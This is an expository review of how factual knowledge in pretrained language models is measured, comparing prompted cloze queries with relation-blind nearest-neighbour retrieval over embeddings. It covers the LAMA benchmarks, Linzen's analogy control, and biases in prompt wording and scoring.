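# Nearest-neighbour retrieval and prompted queries as measures of what pretrained models know

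## Facts, prompts and embeddings: the background

Language models learn some facts from text, such as which city is the capital of a country, who wrote a book or where a composer was born. Researchers have two quick ways to check whether a model has learned a particular fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. One is to give the model the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is ..." and see which word it ranks highest as the continuation. The other is to compare the lists of a few hundred numbers that represent words like "France", "Paris", "Rome" and "Madrid", either inside the model or in a separate table of word vectors. The experimenter computes which city's list is closest to the list for France and takes that city as the answer.

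Both procedures may well return Paris, but only the sentence mentions capitals. The lookup uses only "France", so it would also return Paris to someone looking for the French city that is the seat of the European Parliament, which is Strasbourg. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023) lists both procedures as forms of factual probing, which means testing a model against a set of known facts.

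Such facts usually come as triples of subject, relation and object, for example (France, capital, Paris). A *prompted query* is text that names the subject and the relation and leaves the object for the model to supply or score. *Relation-blind retrieval* chooses the candidate whose vector is nearest to the subject's, with no information about the relation in the query vector. *Relation-aware retrieval* is a hybrid that chooses the candidate nearest to a vector computed from text naming both the subject and the relation.

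### Models, tokens and vectors

Two kinds of language model appear in this literature. A left-to-right model, the design behind the GPT series, assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text given everything before it. The probability of a whole passage is then a product:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

A masked model fills gaps using the words on both sides, whereas a left-to-right model can use only the words before the gap. The best-known masked model is BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google trained it by picking 15% of the pieces of each passage at random, blanking out most of them, and having the network predict the originals.

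BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. Its tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) gives the example of "lossless", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "loss" and "less". Splitting affects names most. The surname Marais becomes "Mara" and "is", so BERT has no single stored vector for it, and finding the nearest neighbour of Jean Marais requires first building a vector from the pieces.

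BERT first looks up each token in a fixed table of vectors. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT-base and 24 in the larger BERT-large, and each layer recomputes every token's vector using the other tokens in the passage. The result for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*, a vector of 768 numbers in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the gap into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

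A *static embedding* is a vector looked up in a table, so a word or entity has the same vector in every context. Course slides from Stanford use the example of "bank", which has the same static vector in a sentence about a picnic by the river and in one about withdrawing cash, but gets two different vectors from a model that takes the context into account. *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced fastText, the static method that matters most for what follows. The method represents a word as the sum of vectors for the short character sequences inside it, so it can produce a vector even for a word that never occurred in its training text.

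### What it means for two vectors to be close

Embeddings carry meaning because words that turn up in similar surroundings tend to mean similar things, an idea linguists worked out in the 1950s. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for vectors in opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for the same direction. It ignores length, which is convenient when some words have higher counts than others. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) count how often certain words occur near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. The counts are (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". The vector for "information" is more than twice as long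 as the one for "digital" because its counts are higher, yet the cosine between them is 0.996. The cosine between "cherry" and "information" is 0.018.

Words can be close in this way for different reasons. Jurafsky and Martin separate similarity (cat and dog) from relatedness, which psychologists call association (coffee and cup). Coffee and cups are not alike, but people drink coffee from cups. In their plot of word vectors, the neighbours of "sweet" include honey, candy, juice and chocolate. For facts about entities, *association* will mean a tie between two entities that leaves the relation unspecified. A high cosine between France and Paris is evidence of an association, but does not by itself show that Paris is the capital of France.

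### LAMA and the idea of a model as a knowledge base

Prompted queries became a standard measure in 2019, when Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues published *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* Their working definition was that a model knows a triple if it can predict the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact. For each relation in their main data, they wrote one template by hand, such as "[subject] was born in [object]", filled in the subject and left the object blank.

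Their test collection, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), draws on four sources. Google-RE supplies 5,527 facts about dates of birth, places of birth and places of death. ConceptNet supplies 11,458 commonsense facts, and the question-answering set SQuAD supplies 305 questions, rewritten as fill-in-the-blank sentences. The largest part, T-REx, holds 34,039 facts from 41 relations in Wikidata, a public database of triples, with at most 1,000 facts per relation. Every object is a single token, because filling a blank several tokens long would have added settings to tune and made the measurement less clear.

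Each model had to rank about 21,000 tokens, those that the vocabularies of all the tested models had in common. This list is the *candidate set*, the possible answers among which a measure must choose. The headline score is *precision at one*, the share of facts for which the top-ranked candidate is the correct object. For the set T of triples belonging to one relation,

$$P@1=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(s,r,o)\in T}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{o}=o\right]$$

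where ô is the top-ranked candidate and the bracket counts 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The overall figure is the mean across relations, so a relation with a hundred facts weighs as much as one with a thousand. *Hit@k* is the looser version, the share of facts with the correct object among the top k. Petroni and colleagues called this "precision at k"; others prefer "hits" because "precision" already means something else in information retrieval.

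BERT-large scored 32.3% on T-REx, compared with 22.0% for always answering with the relation's most frequent object. A conventional system that extracts triples from text scored 33.8%, but it was given sentences known to express the facts and generous help in matching names to entities. The correct object was among BERT's ten highest-ranked predictions about 60% of the time. Scores varied widely by type of relation. BERT-large scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as capitals, and 24.3% on relations where a subject can have many objects and an object many subjects.

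This looked remarkable for a model that nobody had trained to store facts. Building a knowledge base by hand or by extraction takes a schema, annotators and a pipeline in which errors accumulate. Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models trained on ever larger corpora "might become a viable alternative", and the phrase "language models as knowledge bases" came into common use. They also argued that their scores were a lower bound on what the models knew, because a better template might have elicited more facts.

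That argument covers only errors that make the score too low, as when a clumsy template hides a fact the model has learned. The score can also be too high, because a model can get an answer right without having learned the fact. The paper notes that BERT might have learned which objects go with which subjects from co-occurrence alone, without learning the relation between them. It also reports that BERT did better on relations whose subjects and objects had similar vectors, measured with separate word embeddings.

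### LAMA-UHN: taking out the easy guesses

A model can guess a correct answer from a person's name without knowing the fact. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) gives an example from BERT-base. The model correctly answers that the native language of the actor Jean Marais is French, but it may have guessed this because Jean is a typical French name. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname, it wrongly answers Italian.

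To see how much such guessing contributed, Poerner and colleagues filtered LAMA's Google-RE and T-REx parts down to a subset they named LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". The first filter deletes every triple whose answer appears inside the subject's name, as with Apple Watch and Apple. This removes 12% of all triples and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second applies to relations such as nationality, birthplace and native language. For each part of a person's name, BERT completes a sentence like "Jean is a common name in the following language: ...". The filter deletes the triple if the correct answer is among BERT's top three for either part. This removes more than half of the native-language questions.

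BERT-base fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the string filter and to 20.2% after both. Poerner and colleagues also ran BERT with the subject's name replaced by a single vector for the entity, learned from Wikipedia's text and links. That version fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, which suggests that the filters didn't just leave harder questions behind. The spelling of names therefore seems to account for most of BERT's loss. The drop still doesn't measure how many answers BERT guessed from names, because a filter removes a question like the one about Jean Marais whether or not BERT had also learned the fact. The name filter is also built on BERT's own associations, so it may fit other models less well.

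### Typing and ranking

In one example from Petroni and colleagues, BERT-large completed "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ..." with Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna as its five best guesses. The right answer is Florence, so this is a failure under precision at one, even though the model's top five out of 21,000 tokens were all Italian cities.

Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, divide the task into *typing* and *ranking*. For "The capital of France is ...", typing means finding the right kind of answer, a city, and ranking means finding the right one among answers of that kind. They regard ranking as the step that requires knowledge, and they isolate it by restricting the candidates to the objects that occur with the relation in question, about 151 per relation on average. In the example, every candidate is then a capital,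 and the model only has to rank the right one first.

Restricting the candidates to answers of the right type makes the two measures comparable, because retrieval that ignores the relation cannot select for type. In a full vocabulary, the nearest neighbour of "France" might be another country or an adjective, and only the restricted list guarantees that a city comes back. The candidate set therefore supplies some information about the relation, even though the query vector supplies none. The restriction also changes what a score means, so a precision figure is almost impossible to interpret without its candidate set. BERT-base scored 31.1% on T-REx when it ranked 21,000 tokens and 39.6% in the typed test, where static fastText vectors narrowly beat it.

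### Three things "the model encodes this fact" can mean

Papers in this area freely describe models as knowing, storing or encoding facts, but these terms have no agreed definition. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared the field's usage with philosophers' definitions and found gaps and inconsistencies. Comparing the two measures only requires distinguishing three claims.

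The weakest is that the fact is *readable*, meaning that some method can recover it from the model's vectors. The method may be as simple as cosine similarity, or it may be a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, trained a linear probe to judge whether an answer to a question was correct, and tested it on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They scored each question by the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher. In all three models, the probe ranked answers better than the model's own output probabilities did. The relative improvement averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

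A model does not necessarily use the information that can be decoded from its vectors. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) describes the presence of information in the vectors as necessary but not sufficient for the model to use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, likewise distinguish information that an outsider can decode from information that the computation uses. Researchers usually test for use by intervening on the model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), for instance, removes a property from the hidden states and measures whether the model's behaviour changes.

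A stronger claim is that the model produces the fact when prompted. Petroni and colleagues used this definition, but whether a model meets it can depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave two copies of a small model identical training on invented facts of the form "The capital of X is Y". Both copies could complete that sentence almost perfectly. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", one copy gave the answer 97.7% of the time and the other never did. The only difference was that the first copy had earlier been trained on other facts in several formats.

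The same gap appears in far larger systems. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encode 95–98% of 2,150 facts taken from Wikipedia but cannot recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually gets it right after reading the original passage up to the answer, and as known if the model also correctly answers four separate questions, two of them in the reverse direction. Both tests measure what a model states, so "encoded" here means that the model states the fact when given a very generous prompt.

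The strongest claim is that the model *uses* the fact in other tasks. Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models*, using models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They first collected the LAMA facts that each model predicted correctly. From those facts alone they built a search task in which the model is given a question, such as where Barack Obama graduated, and must pick the document with the right answer from among others that each alter some part of the fact. They fine-tuned each model on 60% of its own facts and tested it on the rest. Every model fell well short of perfect accuracy, even though it had already stated each of these facts when prompted. Larger models could state more facts, but the gap between stating and using them persisted. These models are old, and the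 result may not hold for current ones.

Relation-blind retrieval tests a narrow form of readability, namely whether one fixed rule, with no training and no mention of the relation, picks the object out of a given list. A probe might still succeed where this rule fails. A prompted query tests what the model states. When the experimenter scores a short list of candidates instead of letting the model write freely, the query becomes a forced choice, and the model can choose correctly even on facts it would never generate on its own. Neither measure tests use, which requires a further task such as the document search or an intervention on the hidden states.

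## How nearest-neighbour retrieval answers without knowing the relation

Relation-blind retrieval needs only a table of vectors, a subject and a list of possible answers. Dufter and colleagues ran it on fastText vectors in four steps:

1. Split the subject's name into tokens, look up the static vector of each token and average them into one vector, $e_s$.
2. Build a vector $e_c$ in the same way for every candidate $c$ in the candidate set $C$.
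3. Compute the cosine between $e_s$ and each $e_c$.
4. Return the candidate with the highest cosine.

In one line, the answer for subject s is

$$\hat{o}(s)=\arg\max_{c\in C}\ \cos(e_s,e_c)$$

The relation does not appear on the right-hand side. For example, suppose the candidates are three Austrian cities with the following invented cosines.

| Candidate | Cosine with Austria (invented) |
|---|---|
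| Vienna | 0.71 |
| Salzburg | 0.66 |
| Graz | 0.60 |

For Austria, retrieval returns Vienna. This is right if the question was about the country's capital, but wrong if it was about its second-largest city (Graz) or Mozart's birthplace (Salzburg). Retrieval runs the same computation for all three questions, so it produces the same ranking, with Vienna first and Salzburg second. A prompted query uses different text for each question, so its answer can change.

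### Choices that change the answer

The most important choice is whether the method may return the subject itself. Any vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, the highest possible value, so the subject ranks first whenever it is a candidate. This does not matter when the subjects are countries and the candidates are cities. But for a relation such as "shares a border with", both are countries, so the method will return France as the answer for France unless the subject is excluded.

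Removing the subject from the list solves that problem but creates another. The capital of Luxembourg is also called Luxembourg, and a static table has one vector for the name. Retrieval gets this capital right if the subject stays on the list, but cannot if it is removed. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, describe the same problem in word analogies, where the usual practice is to exclude all the words in the question. A solver can then complete "blood is to red as snow is to ..." with "white", but it cannot complete "snow is to white as sugar is to ..." because "white" is already in the question.

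Averaging the token vectors also makes a name similar to the tokens it contains, even if those tokens are unrelated in the table. If "Apple" and "Watch" have perpendicular vectors of equal length, their average lies at 45 degrees to each, which gives "Apple Watch" a cosine of about 0.71 with "Apple". Retrieval would then probably return the right manufacturer only because the answer is part of the question. Poerner and colleagues' string filter removes triples of this kind from LAMA.

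The nearest neighbour also depends on the measure of closeness. A plain dot product favours long vectors, so it can give a different neighbour from cosine similarity. Transformer hidden states distort cosines in further ways.

### Limits that no embedding can overcome

Some errors follow from the formula alone. Take m relations that share the same subjects and the same candidate set, and suppose that each subject has a different correct answer for every relation. Retrieval returns one candidate per subject, and that candidate can match at most one of the m correct answers $o_1(s),\dots,o_m(s)$:

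$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{o}(s)=o_r(s)\right]\le\frac{1}{m}$$

The bound still holds after averaging over subjects, so mean precision at one cannot exceed 1/m. For the three questions about Austria, it cannot exceed one third. Better training data or longer vectors would not raise this limit, because the inequality holds for any vectors. By the same reasoning, mean Hit@k cannot exceed k/m when k is smaller than m.

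The ceiling is higher when relations share an answer. Vienna is both the capital and the largest city of Austria, so answering "Vienna" to questions about Austria's capital, largest city and second-largest city gets two of the three right. The ceiling also applies only to the average across relations, and retrieval may score 100% on any one of them. A benchmark with one question per subject would therefore never reveal the ceiling, but one that asks for both the birthplace and the place of death of the same people would, at least for those who died somewhere other than their birthplace.

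Rogers and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about embeddings in general. They argue that a word can take part in hundreds of relations, so no space can place it close to every word it is related to. They also don't think a general-purpose space should do this, since it should only reflect how words occur in text.

A further limit comes from the symmetry of cosine:

$$\cos(e_s,e_o)=\cos(e_o,e_s)$$

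The similarity score between Leopold Mozart and his son Wolfgang is the same in both directions, so it cannot indicate which of them is the father. The same problem arises with teachers and pupils, or with a company and the firm that bought it. When the subject and object are of different kinds, the candidate set hides the problem, because a list of cities contains no countries.

Retrieval can be more accurate in one direction than the other even though the scores are symmetric, because each direction ranks a different set of candidates. The nearest country to Graz may well be Austria even though the nearest city to Austria is Vienna. A method that ignores the relation can therefore do well on "which country is this city in?" and badly on the inverse question, using the same cosines.

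Only the candidate set carries any information about the relation, so how much a correct answer shows depends on which candidates are in it. Dufter and colleagues' lists, which hold only objects of the relation in question, can do more than restrict answers to the right type. A list of national capitals includes Vienna, Paris, Rome and Prague but not Salzburg or Graz, so almost any association between Austria and Vienna is enough to select Vienna. In a list of Austrian cities, Vienna's association with Austria has to be stronger than Salzburg's, and being the capital is only one of several possible reasons why it might be. A correct answer from the list of capitals is therefore weak evidence that the vectors encode which city is the capital.

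### Linzen's control for word analogies

Five years before Dufter and colleagues used this rule to measure factual knowledge, Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, proposed it as a control for a different test. Word analogies have the form "a is to a* as b is to ...", for example "man is to king as woman is to ...". The standard solution, known as the offset method, subtracts the vector of a from that of a*, adds the difference to b and returns the nearest word:

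$$x^*=\arg\max_{x}\ \cos(x,\ a^*-a+b)$$

Many researchers took the success of this method as evidence that embeddings encode a relation as a consistent direction, so that the step from man to king is also the step from woman to queen. Linzen pointed out that the method can also succeed without a consistent direction. The vectors for "scream" and "screaming" are probably close together, as are those for "debug" and "debugging". The offset from "debug" to "debugging" is then short, so adding it to "scream" gives a point near "scream". The nearest permitted word to that point may be "screaming" whichever way the offset points.

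To find out how often this happens, Linzen dropped the offset altogether. The control, called ONLY-B, returns the nearest neighbour of b, apart from the words in the question:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x\notin\{a,\,a^*,\,b\}}\ \cos(x,b)$$

This is relation-blind retrieval with nearly the whole vocabulary as its candidate set. A little algebra shows how the two methods are connected. If all word vectors have length one, the offset method ranks each word x by

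$$x\cdot b\;+\;x\cdot(a^*-a)$$

and the term on the left is the ONLY-B score. All the information about the relation is in the term on the right.

Linzen ran both methods on 14 categories of analogy that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google had published in 2013. The categories range from plurals and verb forms to capitals and currencies, and each has between 506 and 4,524 problems. The vectors came from word2vec, which learns static embeddings from the words surrounding each word. Linzen used three sets of vectors, s2, s5 and s10, which were trained on the same web text and Wikipedia articles but differed in how many neighbouring words on each side counted as context. The last column below is the difference between the other two.

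| Space | Context on each side | Offset method | Margin over ONLY-B | ONLY-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s2 | 2 words | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| s5 | 5 words | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| s10 | 10 words | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The offset method beat the control in every category, but by very different amounts. On plurals in s5, ONLY-B scored 0.70 with no information about the relation being tested. Linzen also subtracted the offset instead of adding it, which moves the query in the wrong direction, and still solved 45% of the plurals. These scores show that plurals lie close to their singulars, but provide little evidence about whether the space has a direction for "plural of".

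The offset method hardly worked when Linzen allowed the words in the question as answers. It returned b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%. The offset was usually too small to move the query away from b, and much of the method's success came from the rule excluding the question's words. Some researchers have since reported scores with and without this rule. *Sentence Analogies* (2020) does so when applying the same arithmetic to vectors for whole sentences.

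Linzen's remaining test reversed each analogy, so that "debug is to debugging as scream is to ..." became "debugging is to debug as screaming is to ...". Reversal changes only the sign of the offset, so a pure test of consistent offsets should give the same accuracy both ways. Accuracy fell by 0.11 on average. For American cities and their states, it fell from 0.69 when going from city to state to 0.17 in reverse, where a state such as Illinois has many possible cities. Common capitals each pair with a single country, yet accuracy was still only 0.53 from country to capital, against 0.90 from capital to country. Across the categories, the offset method's changes in accuracy correlated with those of ONLY-B at r = 0.72, so much of the difference between the two directions seems to come from how crowded the neighbourhoods are.

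Linzen recommended that future studies report ONLY-B alongside the offset method, and the table shows why. s5 has the highest raw accuracy of the three spaces and s2 the lowest, but s2 has the largest margin over the control and so offers the most evidence of consistent offsets.

The same reasoning applies to prompted queries about facts. A score of 60% on some relation means little until one knows what relation-blind retrieval scores on the same triples with the same candidates. The informative figure is the margin for each relation r:

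$$\Delta_r=P@1_r^{\text{prompted}}-P@1_r^{\text{blind}}$$

Averaging over relations first would hide the differences between them, just as Linzen's overall scores hide the result for plurals. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) uses a score computed without knowing the relation, and looks at it one relation at a time inside a 7-billion-parameter language model.

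If retrieval already scores 0.90 on a relation, a prompted query's margin over it can be at most 0.10, however well the model knows the relation. When the margin is near zero, the two measures may still succeed on different triples, which only an item-by-item comparison would show.

### How much the offset adds for named entities

Linzen's critique prompted others to measure the margin on a larger scale. In *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017) pooled 152,251 analogies in 147 categories and solved them with word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. They measured the reciprocal rank of the correct word (1 for first place, 0.5 for second and so on) instead of accuracy. Their baseline was more generous than ONLY-B because it used the better of the correct word's two ranks, one among the neighbours of b and the other among the neighbours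 of a*.

On the plurals from the Google set, the offset method scored 0.841 against a baseline of 0.711. On common capitals it scored 0.950 against 0.200. It closed 94% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score on capitals, compared with 45% on plurals, so it helped much more on capitals even after allowing for the high baseline on plurals. The mean gain was 0.420 for categories with named entities and 0.345 for inflections such as verb endings. For other relations of meaning, such as synonyms and opposites, it was about zero.

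This may be weaker evidence than it seems that static vectors contain facts about entities, because Finley and colleagues' baseline searched the whole vocabulary. With no information about the relation, it had to find words of the right type as well as rank them. The offset from Athens to Greece may help mainly with finding the right type, by moving the query from the part of the space where cities lie to the part where countries lie. The closeness of Vienna and Austria could then be enough to pick out the right country.

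*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) separates these effects by comparing the offsets of true pairs, such as France–Paris and China–Beijing, with those of shuffled pairs, such as France–Beijing. The true offsets should be more parallel than the shuffled ones if the space has a direction for "capital of", but about equally parallel if it only keeps countries apart from capitals. The paper's pairing consistency score is 0.5 when the two sets of offsets are indistinguishable and 1 when they separate perfectly.

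For word2vec, the score was 0.851 on inflections but only 0.559 on a group of ten relations labelled encyclopaedic, which includes capitals. Within that group, the average cosine between offsets was 0.198 for true pairs and 0.170 for shuffled ones, so most of the shared direction was there even when the partners were wrong. The other embeddings tested scored between 0.513 and 0.674 on these relations. The highest score was for Numberbatch, which also uses a hand-built knowledge base. Capitals may score higher than the group as a whole, since it also contains animal sounds and the colours of things.

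These results help explain how a method that ignores the relation can compete when every candidate is of the right type. If an offset mainly supplies the type, restricting the candidates to that type makes the offset largely redundant, and leaving the relation out of the query hurts performance less than Finley and colleagues' margins would suggest.

### Whether embeddings encode relations at all

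Fournier and colleagues attribute these problems to the test rather than the embeddings. All the embeddings they tried scored above chance on pairing consistency, most clearly for inflections, so some relations correspond to directions. But when they broke down the offset method's score, the largest term was usually the similarity between b and the correct answer, which far outweighed the part that depends on parallel offsets.

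Rogers and colleagues are more pessimistic about the directions themselves. They tested word2vec and GloVe, which learns static vectors from counts of words that occur together, on about 98,000 questions covering 40 relations. Accuracy fell as the correct answer lay farther from b. Two more sophisticated methods showed the same pattern, including one that learns from a set of example pairs. Individual offsets were also erratic. When they tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using ten pairs such as "tell" and "retell", only "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer. The other nine led to words like "marries", "marrying" and "fiancée", even though adding "re-" is a very regular relation.

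*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why consistent directions should exist. It models each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, each of which independently affects how often the word occurs near others. These effects multiply, so taking logarithms turns them into a sum, and vectors built from the logarithms satisfy king − man + woman = queen exactly. The model also explains why analogies survive when researchers remove the word pairs that illustrate them from the corpus, a finding which shows that direct co-occurrence of "king" and "queen" cannot be the whole explanation. The theory does not make the analogy score a sound measurement, because many of the correct answers can still come from neighbours even when a space contains such directions.

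Adding an offset removes one limit of relation-blind retrieval, since reversing a relation reverses the sign of its offset. But comparing two offsets gives the same result in either order, while people's comparisons can depend on the order. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, asked people to rate how similar the relations in two word pairs were, and varied which pair came first. The order significantly changed the ratings in 77 of 500 comparisons, where chance would produce about 25. Raters gave "angry : smile" followed by "exhausted : run" an average of 4.76 out of 7, but only 2.36 in the opposite order. The first order suggests that angry people don't want to smile and exhausted people don't want to run. In the other order, the natural reading is that running causes exhaustion, but smiling doesn't cause anger.

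The newest comparison of the two rules is *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), which uses the answers that human participants and six language models gave to 846 open-ended analogies. The researchers ranked a vocabulary of 2.2 million words with each rule and checked where the answers fell. Similarity to b alone placed 84% of the human answers in the top 0.1% of the vocabulary, compared with 78% for the offset method. For the language models' answers, the figures were 89% and 86%. The offset method did better only down to about rank 33 for the human answers and rank 80 for the models' answers.

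Liu and colleagues then had people rate how well each answer preserved the relation. The models' answers outscored the human ones by more when they fitted the offset better, and by less when they were closer to b. Similarity that ignores the relation therefore predicted well which words people and models would produce, but was a poor guide to which of those words were right.

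## How prompted queries are scored and what distorts them

A language model responds to a prompted query with token probabilities, which the experimenter has to turn into an answer. The four common rules for doing this rest on different assumptions, so the margin between a prompted query and relation-blind retrieval depends partly on the rule.

### Four scoring rules

Let $t_r(s)$ be the template for relation r with the subject s filled in, such as "The capital of Uganda is ...". LAMA's rule takes the most probable token in the vocabulary V:

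$$\hat{o}=\arg\max_{v\in V}P(v\mid t_r(s))$$

This rule assumes that the answer is a single token, which is often false. In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) checked the names of 194 countries. The version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters splits 32% of them into multiple tokens, including Togo, and RoBERTa, a later masked model, splits 88%. The rule also allows only one right answer per question. When the question is which country borders Germany, LAMA lists only Poland, so Denmark counts as an error.

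A second rule chooses only among the members of a candidate set C:

$$\hat{o}=\arg\max_{c\in C}P(c\mid t_r(s)),\qquad P(c\mid t_r(s))=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(c_i\mid t_r(s),c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

With the product, a left-to-right model can score a name of n tokens, as long as the blank comes at the end of the template. The rule assumes that C contains the right answer and that its wrong answers are plausible enough to compete with the right one.

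A masked model predicts each blank separately, so it has no such product. A common substitute puts n blanks in the template for a candidate of n tokens and averages the log probabilities:

$$\text{score}(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(\text{blank}_i=c_i\mid t_r(s))$$

This treats the tokens of a name as independent. For "Buenos Aires", the model scores "Aires" without using "Buenos" as context. Dividing by n keeps long names from scoring lower just because they have more terms, but it introduces its own length bias.

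The fourth rule, which BEAR uses, scores the whole completed sentence. It inserts each candidate into the template and adds up the log probabilities of all N tokens:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P(w_j\mid w_1,\dots,w_{j-1})$$

In the paper's illustration, the sentence about Uganda scores −6.2 with Kampala, −7.1 with Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 with Thimphu and −9.8 with Buenos Aires, so Kampala counts as the model's answer. For masked models, the method hides one token at a time, scores the model's prediction of it from the rest of the sentence, and adds up the scores. If a word is split into several tokens, the method also hides the word's tokens to the right of the one being scored, because a visible "go" would make the "To" of Togo too easy to predict.

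Scoring the whole sentence assumes that differences in probability between candidates reflect the fact and not, say, how common each candidate's name is. When a left-to-right model scores a template that ends with the answer, this gives nearly the same result as scoring only the answer's tokens, because everything before the answer has the same probability for every candidate. The results can differ when the answer comes first. For "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the sentence score combines the chance that a sentence starts with "Kampala" and the chance that "Uganda" follows the rest, so it partly tests whether the model can predict the country from the capital instead of the capital from the country. In a masked model, the candidate affects the score of every other word. Wiland and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly when they scored only the answer's tokens.

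They also built a new test set to go with the rule, with 7,731 facts from 60 relations. Each fact has a single correct answer, and within a relation every candidate is correct equally often. Most relations have at most 25 candidates. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 (2023) scored 66.9%, BERT-base 18.4% and random guessing 4.7%.

### The wording of the prompt

A model may have learned a fact from sentences that look nothing like the template. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, give the example of a model that has read "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" and then has to complete "Barack Obama was born in ...". If it fails, the prompt's wording may be the cause. They therefore tried to raise Petroni and colleagues' lower bound on what models know by using better prompts.

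*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* generates new prompts in two ways. The first method collects Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known triple, and turns the words connecting them into a template. The second translates an existing prompt into German and back to get paraphrases. The paper then tests which prompts work best on a set of triples that doesn't overlap with LAMA.

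BERT-base's accuracy on T-REx rose from 31.1% to 34.1% with the best single prompt for each relation, and to 39.6% with a weighted combination of prompts. For BERT-large, the figures were 32.3%, 39.4% and 43.9%. Changing just one word in the template for sports positions, from "plays in" to "plays at", raised accuracy by 23.2 percentage points. For religion, accuracy was 60 points higher with "x who converted to y" than with "x is affiliated with the y religion".

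Larger models seem to depend less on wording. Wiland and colleagues report that BERT-base's accuracy on capitals fell by about 80% when the template mentioned the seat of government instead of the capital, while Llama 2 showed no such drop.

A prompt may score higher, though, because its wording supplies part of the answer. For the relation "position held", the mined prompt "x is elected y" scored 7.9 points higher than "x has the position of y". Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, point out that the word "elected" already makes "president" a more likely answer than "professor".

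### A preference for common answers

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports more striking cases of this. For the relation "work location", BERT-large scored 11.0% with the template "x used to work in y" and 40.3% with "x was born in y". For citizenship, "x returned to y" scored 43.6%, whereas the hand-written "x is y citizen" scored zero. The higher-scoring prompts describe the relation less well, but they happen to make BERT assign more probability to the places that occur most often as answers in LAMA.

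To test how far this explains BERT's scores, Cao and colleagues built WIKI-UNI, which uses LAMA's 41 relations but makes every object of a relation the answer equally often. BERT-large's precision fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. Its predictions hardly adapted to the more even spread of answers. The five most common answers to each relation were correct for only 7.8% of the questions in WIKI-UNI, but BERT gave its five most common predictions for 52.2% of them. For more than half of the relations, the distributions of its predictions on the two collections had a correlation above 0.8.

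Cao and colleagues also blanked out the subject, leaving prompts such as "... was born in ...". In more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions from these prompts had a correlation above 0.6 with its predictions when the subjects were included. A set of prompts scored better on LAMA the closer its predictions without subjects were to LAMA's answer distribution. Cao and colleagues concluded that BERT's answers were mostly guesses based on the prompt, with moderate guidance from the subject.

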